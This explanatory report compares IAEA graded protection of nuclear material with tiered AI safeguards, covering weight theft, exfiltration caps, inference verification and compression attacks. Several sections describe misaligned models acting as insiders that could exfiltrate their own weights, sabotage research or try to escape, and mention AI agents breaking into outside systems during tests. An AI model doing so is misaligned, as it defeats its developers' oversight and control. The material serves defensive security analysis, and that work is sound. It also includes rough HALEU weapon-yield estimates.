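# Graded Physical Protection of Nuclear Material as a Model for AI Safeguards Tied to Capability

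## How nuclear material is protected and how AI developers tier their safeguards

Physical protection means the measures that prevent, detect and respond to theft of nuclear material or sabotage of nuclear facilities. They include fences, alarms, vaults, armed guards, staff background checks and, increasingly, computer security. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and verifies that it stays peaceful, publishes guidance on how strong these measures should be. Under this guidance, a state sorts nuclear material into three categories by its usefulness for a nuclear explosive and requires the strongest protection for the most dangerous category. Since 2023, several developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have written similar rules for themselves. They commit to stronger safeguards for a model once it can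 give serious help with, for example, a biological weapon.

Because the two systems are similar, AI developers could borrow from the physical protection of nuclear material. It has been practiced for half a century and includes methods for describing an attacker and testing whether the guards would win. AI developers face some of the same questions with much less experience. Whether the nuclear methods would work for AI depends on the details of each system.

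The nuclear system puts much of its effort into guarding material because getting that material is the main obstacle for a non-state group trying to build a weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) explains that a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond such a group, but it might still manage a crude device using public information. The top category of material starts at only 2 kilograms of unirradiated plutonium. Sabotage is the other concern, because an attack on a power plant's safety systems could release radiation far outside the fence without anyone stealing anything.

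### Who protects nuclear material

The state where nuclear material is located is responsible for its physical protection. The state passes the laws, assesses who might attack and decides how much risk to accept. It also appoints a competent authority, a regulator independent of the bodies that promote or use nuclear energy, which turns the law into requirements, licenses sites and inspects them. The operator, the licence holder that runs the facility, has prime responsibility for protecting it. The operator installs the sensors, trains the staff and must satisfy the competent authority that the whole system works. Police or soldiers often supply the heavier part of the armed response, so the operator's plan has to fit with theirs.

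The IAEA is not part of this chain. It drafts guidance with experts from its member states, runs training and, when a state asks, sends a team to compare national practice with the guidance. The team can recommend improvements, such as a better fence, but cannot order them. *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-governmental organisation, reports more than 100 of these advisory missions since 1996. One team visited the Mihama nuclear power plant in Japan in July 2024, according to the IAEA's annual report on nuclear security (2025).

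The word "safeguards" means different things in the two fields. In IAEA usage, safeguards are the checks by which inspectors verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. Physical protection is the state's own defense of that material against thieves, saboteurs and disloyal employees. AI developers use "safeguards" for measures that limit misuse or theft of a model, or harmful actions by it, such as filters on its answers or locks on the computers that hold it. AI safeguards therefore correspond to physical protection, and hardly at all to IAEA safeguards. The two nuclear terms are easily confused because the treaties under which countries sell uranium to one another are called "safeguards agreements" but also contain physical protection clauses.

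### How protection works

Under a graded approach, protection becomes stronger as the possible consequences of a malicious act grow. A few grams of plutonium in a university laboratory need less protection than a store of separated plutonium at a reprocessing plant, because a theft from the store could lead to a nuclear explosion. Requiring the same guards at both would either waste money on the laboratory or leave the store underprotected.

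Defence in depth means that an adversary has to overcome several layers of protection, of different kinds, before reaching the target. The layers can be physical, like walls and fences, technical, like sensors, or organisational, like a rule that nobody enters a vault alone. At a typical site, the layers are nested areas. *Developments in The IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* (Everton, Bayer and Carlson, 2010) describes an outer limited access area, which often needs little more than the general site fence. Inside it are the more heavily guarded protected area and the vital area, which holds equipment whose sabotage could release radiation. Layers need to fail separately to be useful, so two fences whose alarms share one power cable are closer to a single layer.

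Within these layers, a protection system has to detect an intrusion, delay the intruder, and respond with a force able to stop the attack. Detection counts only once somebody has confirmed that the alarm is real. The guards must then arrive before the intruder gets through the remaining barriers, so barriers the intruder passed before detection give them no extra time. Suppose a camera operator confirms an intrusion at the fence, the doors and vault still ahead would hold the intruders for eight minutes, and the guards need five. The guards arrive in time. If the first confirmed alarm instead comes from the vault door, with two minutes of cutting left, the same guards arrive too late, however thick the outer walls were.

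Employees with access can disrupt this sequence because they can walk through most of the barriers on an ordinary working day. NTI states that nearly every documented case of nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known involved an insider, and it considers the current IAEA recommendations on insiders too thin.

### From a booklet to an international standard

The IAEA's Director General convened a panel of experts whose recommendations on physical protection appeared as a booklet in 1972. A revised version followed in 1975 as INFCIRC/225 (INFCIRC stands for "information circular"), and later revisions have kept that number. The IAEA's index page for the circular, *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, lists revisions in 1977, 1989, 1993 and 1999. Revision 5, the current text, appeared in January 2011.

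The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, a treaty that developed alongside the circular, opened for signature in 1980 and entered into force in 1987. It binds the states that join it, but it originally covered mainly international transport and dealt more with what to protect than with how. Everton and colleagues, who worked for Australia's nuclear regulator, show how the two texts influenced each other. The Convention's negotiators adopted elements of Revision 1, including its table of material categories, and Revision 3 then brought the circular into line with the Convention. Revision 4 added a chapter on sabotage and the idea of a design basis threat, a written description of the adversary that the protection must defeat. A group of experts drew twelve Fundamental Principles from Revision 4, including the graded approach and defence in depth, and the IAEA's Board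 of Governors adopted them in September 2001. The parties to the Convention wrote the principles into a 2005 Amendment, which also extended the treaty to material in domestic use, storage and transport and to the sabotage of facilities. The Amendment took effect in 2016 and requires its parties to apply the principles as far as is reasonable and practicable.

Revision 5 was the first revision after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but its draft did not contain the words "terrorism" or "terrorist". Everton and colleagues explain that the fundamentals of Revision 4 were sound and that the design basis threat already gave states the flexibility to include terrorists. This arrangement is useful because each state keeps its description of potential attackers outside the international text and can update it without renegotiating that text.

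Unlike the Convention, INFCIRC/225 is not binding. Lackner (2025), a former IAEA nuclear security officer, reports in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* that many national regulators follow its spirit but not its exact wording, most commonly in countries with advanced nuclear programmes. Supply agreements, export controls and national laws nevertheless give it force. All of Australia's uranium supply agreements require the partner to apply INFCIRC/225 to the material, and the United States and Canada have similar clauses in theirs. A reprocessing arrangement between the United States and India also provides for visits in which the supplier's officials can look at perimeters and alarm stations. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a set of exporting states that coordinate their controls, uses INFCIRC/225 as the measure of effective physical protection when its members sell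 certain nuclear goods. Many states also refer to it in their own laws.

This use in contracts has shaped the text. Since 2006 the IAEA has arranged its guidance in a Nuclear Security Series of four tiers, running from general principles down to technical handbooks. Revision 5, whose full title is *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), is No. 13 in the series and belongs to the second tier. The drafters kept practical detail that the series would normally leave to lower tiers, because a supplier state needs wording precise enough to hold a customer to. Much of the detail is still in other documents. Revision 5 has 57 pages, while the lead guide to implementing it, the IAEA's *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2018), has 120.

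The IAEA is working on a sixth revision of its recommendations. In a review that began in 2019, experts from more than 60 states concluded that only limited changes were needed. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024), the project plan for Revision 6, schedules drafting from January 2025 to February 2027, comments from member states in the second half of 2027, and publication in the second quarter of 2029. It keeps the existing structure and allows modest additions on insiders, computer security and new technologies. In February 2026, NTI described the revision as in progress and pressed for more, including a recommendation that states set up programmes against insider threats. Lackner prefers restraint, with broad wording that will hold for at least ten years, because every member state has to agree to each change and national rules take years to catch up.

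If the schedule holds, the successor to Revision 5 will come eighteen years after it. Nuclear regulators can accept that gap because plutonium does not change, and national threat descriptions and lower-tier guides cover the things that do. Rules for AI models have no such fixed subject, because the models' abilities change from one release to the next.

### What a frontier safety framework is

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of such models sets out in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to handle with ordinary precautions, and how the developer will respond if a model has them. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies have revised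 their frameworks since publishing the first versions in 2023 and 2024.

The frameworks use different terms but share a basic mechanism. Each sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. One example would be the ability to guide a person with basic scientific training through making a biological weapon. The developer then runs an evaluation, a set of tests meant to show whether a model has reached a threshold. If it has, the framework requires specific safeguards. Some limit what users can get from the model. Others protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who steals a copy can run it without the developer's filters. Finally, the developer decides whether to continue training, release the model, restrict it or hold it back until the safeguards are ready.

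*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three possible triggers for safeguards: training computation, risk and capability. Computation is easy to measure early but is a poor indicator of danger, so the paper recommends it only as a first filter. The European Union's AI Act similarly presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and places extra duties on their providers. Risk is the most principled trigger, because harm is what matters. A rule could, for instance, say that a model must not raise the probability of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a given number of percentage points, but nobody can yet estimate such numbers reliably. Capability is more closely related to harm than computation is, and easier to test than risk. The paper therefore advises companies to decide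 first how much risk is acceptable, use that figure when choosing capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds from day to day.

The frameworks gained some official standing at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. The commitment was voluntary, and each company could choose its own thresholds. A developer normally writes its own framework, designs most of the tests, judges the results and decides how to act on them, and it can amend the framework afterwards. The operator of a nuclear site has much less control, since it does not decide which category its plutonium belongs to or how capable an attacker it must be ready for. Governments have begun to add requirements for AI developers, as the AI Act shows, but the frameworks are still company documents.

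### Earlier comparisons between the two fields

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND examined seven American regimes that make companies adopt security standards, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. They wanted to find out how the US government and AI developers could strengthen security at AI companies, so they studied the nuclear case to see which combination of authority, requirements, inspection and penalties gets firms to comply. One principle they drew from the regimes, proportionality, is close to the graded approach, but it adjusts requirements to a firm's capacity as well as to its level of risk. The nuclear graded approach bases requirements on the material, the threat and the consequences, and does not relax them for a small operator that holds plutonium in the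 top category.

Koessler and colleagues also draw on nuclear practice, but they use nuclear safety, which deals with accidents. The British nuclear regulator, for example, treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable. Engineers can work towards such limits because they can observe how often pumps and valves fail. Past failures are a poor guide to the next theft attempt, because a thief studies the site and chooses the weakest point. Physical protection is designed to stop opponents who plan, so it is the closer comparison for the theft or deliberate misuse of an AI model.

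A separate and growing literature treats AI as a danger to nuclear sites. Lackner and Kara report on meetings in July and October 2025 between nuclear security experts and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The participants expected frontier models to help an attacker mainly with choosing a target and planning the attack, for instance by piecing together a plant's layout from licensing papers and satellite images. Some doubted how much of this help was new, because older software can also sift large amounts of data. Lackner and Kara also note that the two communities had had little contact before then. This work treats the model as a tool for attacking a nuclear site, whereas a comparison of protection systems treats it as the counterpart of the nuclear material being protected. The two subjects overlap when a developer tests whether its model could help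 someone plan a theft from a nuclear store, because the developer's own safeguards depend on evaluations of this kind.

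## Which AI risks resemble the theft of nuclear material

The IAEA recommendations name two acts that states should protect against: sabotage and "unauthorized removal", which covers theft and any other unlawful taking of nuclear material. An insider, a person with authorized access, could commit either act or help an outsider do so.

An AI developer has to guard against different dangers. Someone could steal the model weights, a customer with ordinary access could use the model to do harm, or the model could take harmful action that nobody asked for, such as breaking into another computer system. Of these, weight theft is most like the theft of nuclear material, but the resemblance weakens once the weights have been stolen.

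### Why the IAEA grades theft and sabotage separately

The IAEA categorizes nuclear material by its usefulness for a bomb, so under paragraph 5.2 of the recommendations a state cannot apply the categories directly to sabotage. Fresh fuel for an ordinary power reactor is in Category III, the lowest, because its uranium is too weakly enriched for a bomb, but an attack on the reactor's cooling systems could spread radiation over a wide area. For sabotage, the state therefore works out how much radiation an attack could release and sets the protection accordingly.

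Many sites have to prepare for both theft and sabotage. Under paragraphs 4.3 and 4.4, the operator considers the two sets of requirements together and follows the stricter one where they overlap. For example, if only the rules against sabotage require a guard at a door, the operator still posts one.

Frontier safety frameworks mostly sort models by dangerous ability, which is a reasonable measure of what a thief would gain but a poor measure of the harm a saboteur could do. Suppose a hospital uses a model with modest abilities to suggest drug doses. A terrorist would gain little by stealing it, but someone who secretly altered it could kill patients. A developer that based its protection only on dangerous ability would put this model in the lowest tier for both theft and sabotage.

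*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) partly adopts separate grading. It is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI developers, and it covers the highest of five security levels that RAND proposed in 2024. Its requirements for buildings draw on the standard that US intelligence agencies use for secure rooms. Which parts of that standard apply depends on whether a developer is worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage, autonomous action by models or theft of algorithms.

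### Weight theft, misuse and harmful action by the model

The theft of model weights resembles the theft of nuclear material because someone who steals weights avoids the cost of training, much as someone who steals plutonium avoids having to build a reactor and a reprocessing plant. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). In both cases, the defender also has a definite object to put barriers around.

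The comparison works well for insiders. An engineer who can read the full weights is in a similar position to a technician who can enter the vault, and both employers can keep the number of such people small. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, told AI Frontiers that most work at AI laboratories does not require direct read access to the full weights (*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, 2025). The comparison with nuclear material does not extend to insights about algorithms, which, according to a later RAND report, resist centralization because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An engineer can carry one of these insights out of the building without copying a file. Nuclear weapon designs raise the same difficulty, which a vault does not solve.

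Misuse is much harder to compare to the theft of nuclear material. A customer who asks a model for help with a pathogen takes nothing from the developer, so there has been no unauthorized removal. Like an insider, the customer has been granted access, but a nuclear operator checks each worker's background, limits where the worker can go and can require a second person to be present. A commercial developer may know little more about a customer than an email address and a payment card, and a customer whom the model refuses can rephrase the request and try again. Export controls may be a better nuclear comparison, because exporters must also decide which buyers and uses to refuse.

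Some customers use ordinary access to copy a model. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. This is often legitimate, but an analysis in Just Security describes campaigns, disclosed in February 2026, that used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from other companies' frontier models. Outsiders cannot easily measure how much ability the copiers gained. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that an attacker can also recover approximate weights or details of a model's design through its public interface, and suggests limiting the rate of use if such attacks prove practical. It also notes that refusals might stop a distilled copy from acquiring the original's dangerous abilities, because the original would not demonstrate them. Distillation is therefore a clearer threat to a developer's business than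 to public safety, at least while the refusals hold.

Harmful action by the model itself is closest to the insider threat. Thiergart and colleagues call misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, "a distinct form of insider threat". Such a model already has access to the developer's systems. It could send out its own weights, which would resemble unauthorized removal, or corrupt the research it is working on, which would resemble sabotage. Developers have a practical reason to plan for this, because AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026.

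Several measures against human insiders can also be applied to models. A developer can restrict what a model can access, monitor what it does and require a person to approve its most sensitive actions. Background checks and the threat of prison do not carry over. A two-person rule is also much less effective if both parties are copies of one model, because a flaw in one copy is probably present in the other. Unlike plutonium, a model might try to escape, in which case its barriers have to keep the model in as well as keep outsiders out. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against hostile states to cover much of this threat, and they leave measures specific to misaligned models to later versions of the standard.

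### How copying defeats inventory and recovery

A nuclear operator can discover a theft that the alarms missed by comparing its accounts of how much material it holds, and where, with physical inventories. Paragraphs 4.50 to 4.63 of the recommendations set out what happens when they disagree. The operator confirms the loss with a rapid emergency inventory, within a time limit that the state sets, and notifies the authorities. It then searches the site and may continue off the site if it is in hot pursuit. The state assigns roles to the police and other agencies in advance, and both they and the operator prepare and practice contingency plans. When searchers find the material, the operator secures it in place and later returns it to a suitable facility.

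Almost none of the accounting used to detect missing nuclear material works for AI model weights. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so a later inventory shows nothing missing. The developer has to detect the copying itself, through access logs or unusual network traffic.

For a related reason, recovering stolen model weights does not show that the danger is over. When police find stolen plutonium, they can weigh it to check that all of it is there, and if it is, the danger from that theft has ended. But if they seize a disc of stolen weights, they cannot tell how many other copies exist. The RAND report counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Once weights are public, the report says, securing particular copies has no value.

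*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) tested a partial substitute for accounting, which was to hide identifying marks in the weights so that an investigator who finds a suspicious model can trace its origin. The marks were easy to add and reasonably hard to remove. They could help a court or a government hold somebody responsible, but only after a stolen copy has been found, and they do not stop the copy from working.

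Stolen plutonium remains usable for thousands of years, whereas a stolen model may be out of date within months. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, argue that if a theft is slow enough, the model may no longer be worth having by the time the thief has all of it. This argument is more convincing for a commercial rival than for a terrorist, because a model that can help make a pathogen can still do so after better models appear and its market value collapses.

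Since a developer cannot count on recovering a stolen model, it has to interrupt the theft before the copy is complete. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole, which makes interruption worthwhile even late in the copying. A nuclear operator also wants to stop a thief before the material leaves the site, but if that fails, it can still try to recover the material.

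### A vault that has to serve customers

A nuclear vault can stay shut most of the time because few people need its contents, but a commercial model earns money only when outsiders use it. Each answer to a customer sends data out of the data centre, and Rinberg and colleagues cite volumes of hundreds of gigabytes a day. A thief who controls the server could hide pieces of the model's weights inside those answers. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract the weights through the connection. He contrasted this with encryption keys, where decades of trial and error have shown that a system can use a key 100 million times without exposing it.

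The best reply on the developers' side is that weights are very large files. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed capping the total data that leaves the servers, so that even an attacker with full control of them could not get the weights out. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) puts it, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. A cap, which in physical protection terms is a delay barrier, therefore works against hackers, employees using the network and the model itself, and the defender does not have to guess which of them will try.

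Thiergart and colleagues base their draft on such a cap. The weights sit in an isolated part of the network, the "weight enclave", and hardware limits the rate at which data can leave it. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. They state that this approach works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary.

That condition may not hold for a popular commercial model. A participant in the online discussion of *Text compression can help secure model weights* estimated that a large data centre sends out 1 to 10 terabytes of text a day, and that a frontier model also takes up 1 to 10 terabytes. These are rough guesses based on scattered public remarks. If they are roughly right, a cap high enough to serve customers would also let a thief send out a complete copy in about a day. Customers would notice a theft that fast, because the thief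 would have to replace every genuine answer, so a careful thief would hide a little data in many answers and take longer.

Rinberg and colleagues tried to make this slower method impractical. A language model picks each token partly at random, but the random choices come from a number called a seed, so a second computer with the same model and seed should pick nearly the same tokens. Their system reruns answers on a separate, trusted server and flags tokens that the model would have been unlikely to produce. Small differences between machines still leave a thief some room to hide data. On an open model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), the check cut that room to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. For a one-terabyte model in a data centre with about that much traffic each day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The check does not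 help if the model reveals its own weights as part of its normal output, so it is weaker against a misaligned model than against a hacker.

A thief can compress a model further than its developer would, because the developer needs it to run efficiently, while the thief can accept a copy that needs expensive repair afterwards. Brown and colleagues shrank a small open model to about a sixteenth of its size with little loss of performance after repair. They estimate that compression could shorten a theft from months to days. They also suggest that larger models may shrink by a factor of 100 or more. They infer this from how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and did not show that a repaired frontier model would work as well as the original.

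Combining the two results gives a rough estimate, in which a sixteenfold reduction shortens the 200 days of Rinberg and colleagues to about 12. Brown and colleagues model the defender as having a fixed chance *p* of catching the thief each day, so the thief's chance of finishing in *T* days is (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>. If *p* is 2 percent, a thief who needs 200 days succeeds about 2 percent of the time, and one who needs 12 days succeeds about 78 percent of the time. The 2 percent daily chance is illustrative, and nobody has tried both techniques on the same frontier model. But a developer that sets its cap by the full size of the weights will overestimate how much time it has to catch a thief.

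A stricter cap is possible if less data has to leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable model never write to customers directly. A weaker model would handle the conversation and ask the stronger one questions, which it would answer with only a few bits of information. Limits on outgoing data would be graded, with tighter limits for more capable models. The proposal is at an early stage, and customers would have to accept answers written by the weaker model.

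Another reply is that frontier weights need to exist in only a few places. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes the value concentrated in the data centres that train frontier models as unprecedented. This concentration attracts capable attackers, but it also lets a defender spend heavily on each site, as states do for plutonium stores. Thiergart and colleagues confine each weight enclave to a single facility, although a developer may have several enclaves. They concede that this could make it impractical to train one model across distant data centres, as some developers may want to do. Developers with many customers also have reasons to run copies in many places.

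The draft standard avoids much of the conflict with customers because it is mainly meant for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, where most of the model's value comes from internal work. The network it describes has no outside connections. A model held under these conditions resembles plutonium in a vault much more than a public chatbot does. The nuclear comparison is therefore strongest for models that a developer has not yet released or never will.

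### Whether AI developers have borrowed only the words

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers have taken terms from safety engineering and stripped them of their meaning. A safety case, for example, is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use and environment. They object that Google DeepMind's framework treats it as a source of targets and a kind of mitigation. "Red-teaming" in computer security means staging an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one, but AI developers often use the word for questioning a model until it produces something harmful. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject parallels with the nuclear arms race, partly because AI is not itself a weapon.

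Khlaaf and Myers West say that misuse is not a hazard in the safety engineer's sense, since it does not arise from the system failing at a defined task. That part of their criticism does not apply to a comparison with physical protection, which is a security discipline concerned entirely with malicious acts. The comparison also does not require AI to be a weapon. States guard stored plutonium, which is not itself a weapon, because of what someone could make with it. The critics do expose a weakness in the comparison, because physicists can say how much plutonium a bomb needs, while the harm that a general-purpose model could do depends heavily on who uses it and for what.

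Some security terms keep their established meaning when applied to the theft of model weights. An engineer who can copy the weights is an "insider" in the usual sense, and the draft standard requires familiar precautions, including vetting, monitoring and a two-person rule. "Red-teaming" keeps its older meaning when a team tries to smuggle weights past a developer's defences, and the draft calls for such tests. When developers apply these terms to customers and their questions, most of the nuclear and security practice behind them no longer applies.

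Khlaaf and Myers West's strongest argument is about who decides how much risk is acceptable. They hold that elected representatives and regulators should decide, using engineers' estimates, which is roughly how physical protection of nuclear material works. The draft standard lets the developer designate which models need the highest protection. It also replaces government security clearances with private ones, and names the company's own chief security officer or site security manager as the accreditation authority. Those officers work for the organisation whose protection they approve, though they might still do the job well. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem by listing as an open question whether private vetting of staff can be good enough without government involvement.

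## Sorting nuclear material and AI models into tiers

Anyone who knows what a nuclear material is, how much of it there is and how radioactive it has become in a reactor can look up its category in a published table. AI developers have no such table and have to infer a model's tier from tests of what it can do.

### The IAEA's category table

The table deals mainly with uranium and plutonium. An element's isotopes are forms whose atoms differ in mass, and they are distinguished by number. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction on its own, and less than 1 percent uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched. Reactors also make two bomb materials that hardly exist in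 nature, plutonium (from uranium-238) and uranium-233 (from thorium).

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) copies the IAEA's table into its regulations as *Appendix M to Part 110*. The quantities below come from that appendix.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | At least 2 kg | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
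| Uranium-235 in unirradiated uranium enriched to 20% or more | At least 5 kg | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in unirradiated uranium enriched to at least 10% but less than 20% | No quantity | At least 10 kg | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in unirradiated uranium enriched above the natural level but less than 10% | No quantity | No quantity | At least 10 kg |
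| Uranium-233, unirradiated | At least 2 kg | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Irradiated fuel made from natural or depleted uranium, thorium, or uranium enriched to less than 10% | – | Recommended category; the state may choose another | – |

The uranium-235 rows count only the uranium-235. At an enrichment of 19.75 percent, about 51 kg of uranium contains 10 kg of uranium-235. "Unirradiated" also includes material that has been in a reactor but gives off no more than 1 gray (a unit of absorbed dose) per hour at one metre without shielding. The plutonium row excludes plutonium that is more than 80 percent plutonium-238, an isotope that produces enough heat to power spacecraft. Quantities too small for Category III need only "prudent management practice", as do natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium.

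Each property in the table affects how hard it would be to turn stolen material into a bomb. The element and isotope determine whether the material can explode and how much a bomb would need. According to Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, uranium at the enrichments of ordinary reactor fuel cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Above about 6 percent enrichment, it can sustain a fast chain reaction, but just above that level a weapon would need an impractically large mass. Quantity matters because a thief who gets a tenth of what a bomb needs has to steal the rest elsewhere. Irradiation matters because fuel from a working reactor can injure anyone who tries to carry it away.

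### Adding quantities together

An operator could try to lower the category of its material by dividing it among several buildings. To address this, paragraph 4.8 of the IAEA recommendations calls for a check on whether the quantities in a group of buildings need to be added together. Suppose two buildings inside one fence each hold 3 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Each building alone is in Category II. But if thieves could empty both in one raid, they would take 6 kg, which exceeds the 5 kg threshold for Category I, so both buildings need Category I protection.

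The IAEA's 2018 guide also allows an operator to keep the quantities separate, but only if it shows, and the competent authority agrees, that one adversary is unlikely to take both. The operator can point to separate protection systems, with guards who can deal with attacks on all the locations. It can also put a different group of employees in charge of each building, so that no insider has access to more than one.

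Different materials in one facility also count together, and each state chooses its own formula for combining them. A state could divide each quantity by its Category I threshold and add the fractions, with a total of 1 or more meaning Category I. A site with 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium would then score 1/2 + 3/5 = 1.1, which puts it in Category I although neither material would reach that category alone.

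Quantity has no real counterpart for model weights, because one complete copy is as useful to a thief as ten. Spreading copies among several data centres does not make each copy less dangerous, and it gives thieves more places to try. Aggregation is more relevant to models' capabilities. An attacker might use one model to find a flaw in a computer system and another to write the code that exploits it. If developers apply a threshold to each model separately, both could fall below it even though the pair would exceed it.

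### When radiation or dilution lowers the category

The table puts used fuel from an ordinary power reactor in Category II, although it was no higher than Category III when fresh. In the reactor, some of the uranium turns into plutonium, which typically makes up about 1 percent of the used fuel by weight. About 200 kg of used fuel therefore contains 2 kg of plutonium, and most stores hold far more. The plutonium alone would justify Category I, but the IAEA allows one category lower because the radiation makes the fuel difficult and dangerous to steal. A laboratory that holds only a few used rods, containing less than 2 kg of plutonium in total, can be in Category III.

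Other highly radioactive fuel can also drop one category. If a research reactor's highly enriched fuel contained 5 kg or more of uranium-235 before use, the state may treat it as Category II after use while its radiation stays above 1 gray per hour at one metre. Radiation falls with time, so fuel in storage may have to return to Category I.

At the dose rate set by the 1-gray limit, a person handling the material would begin to suffer serious health effects in less than an hour. The people who devised the rule assumed that this would deter a thief. The IAEA's guide warns that some present-day adversaries have shown they are willing to die for their cause, and tells states to consider carefully whether to allow the reduction at all. The reduction therefore depends on an assumption about the adversary, while the rest of the table describes only the material.

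Dilution can also make material less attractive. A thief who wants plutonium from a very dilute mixture has to carry away much more material and process it further. The same guide says that many states have considered only element, isotope and quantity, which is simple but can lead to excessive protection. It therefore suggests that states also consider how concentrated the material is and how evenly it is spread, which would reward operators for storing it in less useful forms. Before an operator or state reduces protection because of such a feature, however, somebody has to evaluate its likely effect and document the result.

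Training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives it some built-in protection, as radioactivity does for fuel that is too radioactive to carry, but a thief who holds the weights can remove that protection by retraining the model. A developer that kept material on dangerous pathogens out of the training data would have a stronger case for a lower tier, because the thief would have to supply the missing knowledge. Under the IAEA's approach, the developer would still have to show how much difficulty this adds.

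### The dispute over reactor fuel just below 20 percent

Uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent enters Category II at 10 kg of uranium-235 and stays there however large the quantity. A store of 10 tonnes enriched to 19.75 percent is therefore in Category II, even though it contains almost 2 tonnes of uranium-235, while a store of 25 kg enriched to exactly 20 percent is in Category I with only 5 kg.

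The anomaly mattered little while only research reactors used this fuel, called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). But many newer power reactor designs need it in bulk. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) gives a range from hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes.

Kemp and colleagues trace the 20 percent line to decisions by American regulators. In 1954, the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos studied how useful uranium would be for weapons at various enrichments. The US Atomic Energy Commission concluded from the results that uranium below 10 percent was unusable for weapons in any quantity, while uranium between 10 and 20 percent could make a weapon if there was enough of it. The Commission later exempted everything below 20 percent from its domestic security rules, and its successor, the NRC, adopted the same limit in 1979. The reasons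 remain classified, but one likely factor is that a single research reactor held too little HALEU for a bomb, and regulators thought simultaneous thefts from several reactors implausible.

Kemp and colleagues use a formula named after the physicists Serber, Bethe and Feynman to estimate what a larger quantity could do. A bomb's core expands as it explodes, and the chain reaction dies out once the core has expanded too far. The formula estimates the yield from the core's initial size, its size when the reaction dies out, and how fast the reaction grows in between. They conclude that uranium enriched above about 12 percent could make a practical weapon. At 19.75 percent, several hundred to 1,000 kg could match or exceed the 15-kiloton Hiroshima bomb. A sphere of 1,000 kg would be 46 cm across, and the finished weapon might fit in a delivery van.

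The uranium-238 in HALEU emits stray neutrons, which can start the chain reaction too early and reduce a bomb's yield. Kemp and colleagues answer that plutonium from power reactors emits about 300 times as many neutrons as 15 percent HALEU, after adjustment for critical mass, and that bomb designers have nevertheless used it successfully. The neutrons are therefore not a decisive obstacle, though the comparison does not establish that a terrorist group could assemble several hundred kilograms of uranium quickly enough.

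They recommend a new study by weapons laboratory experts and, in the meantime, an enrichment limit of 10 to 12 percent for power reactor fuel. If reactors keep using higher enrichments, they want any quantity of HALEU sufficient for a weapon to be classed as Category I. The change would be substantial, because Category II protection aims to detect a theft early, while Category I protection has to prevent it.

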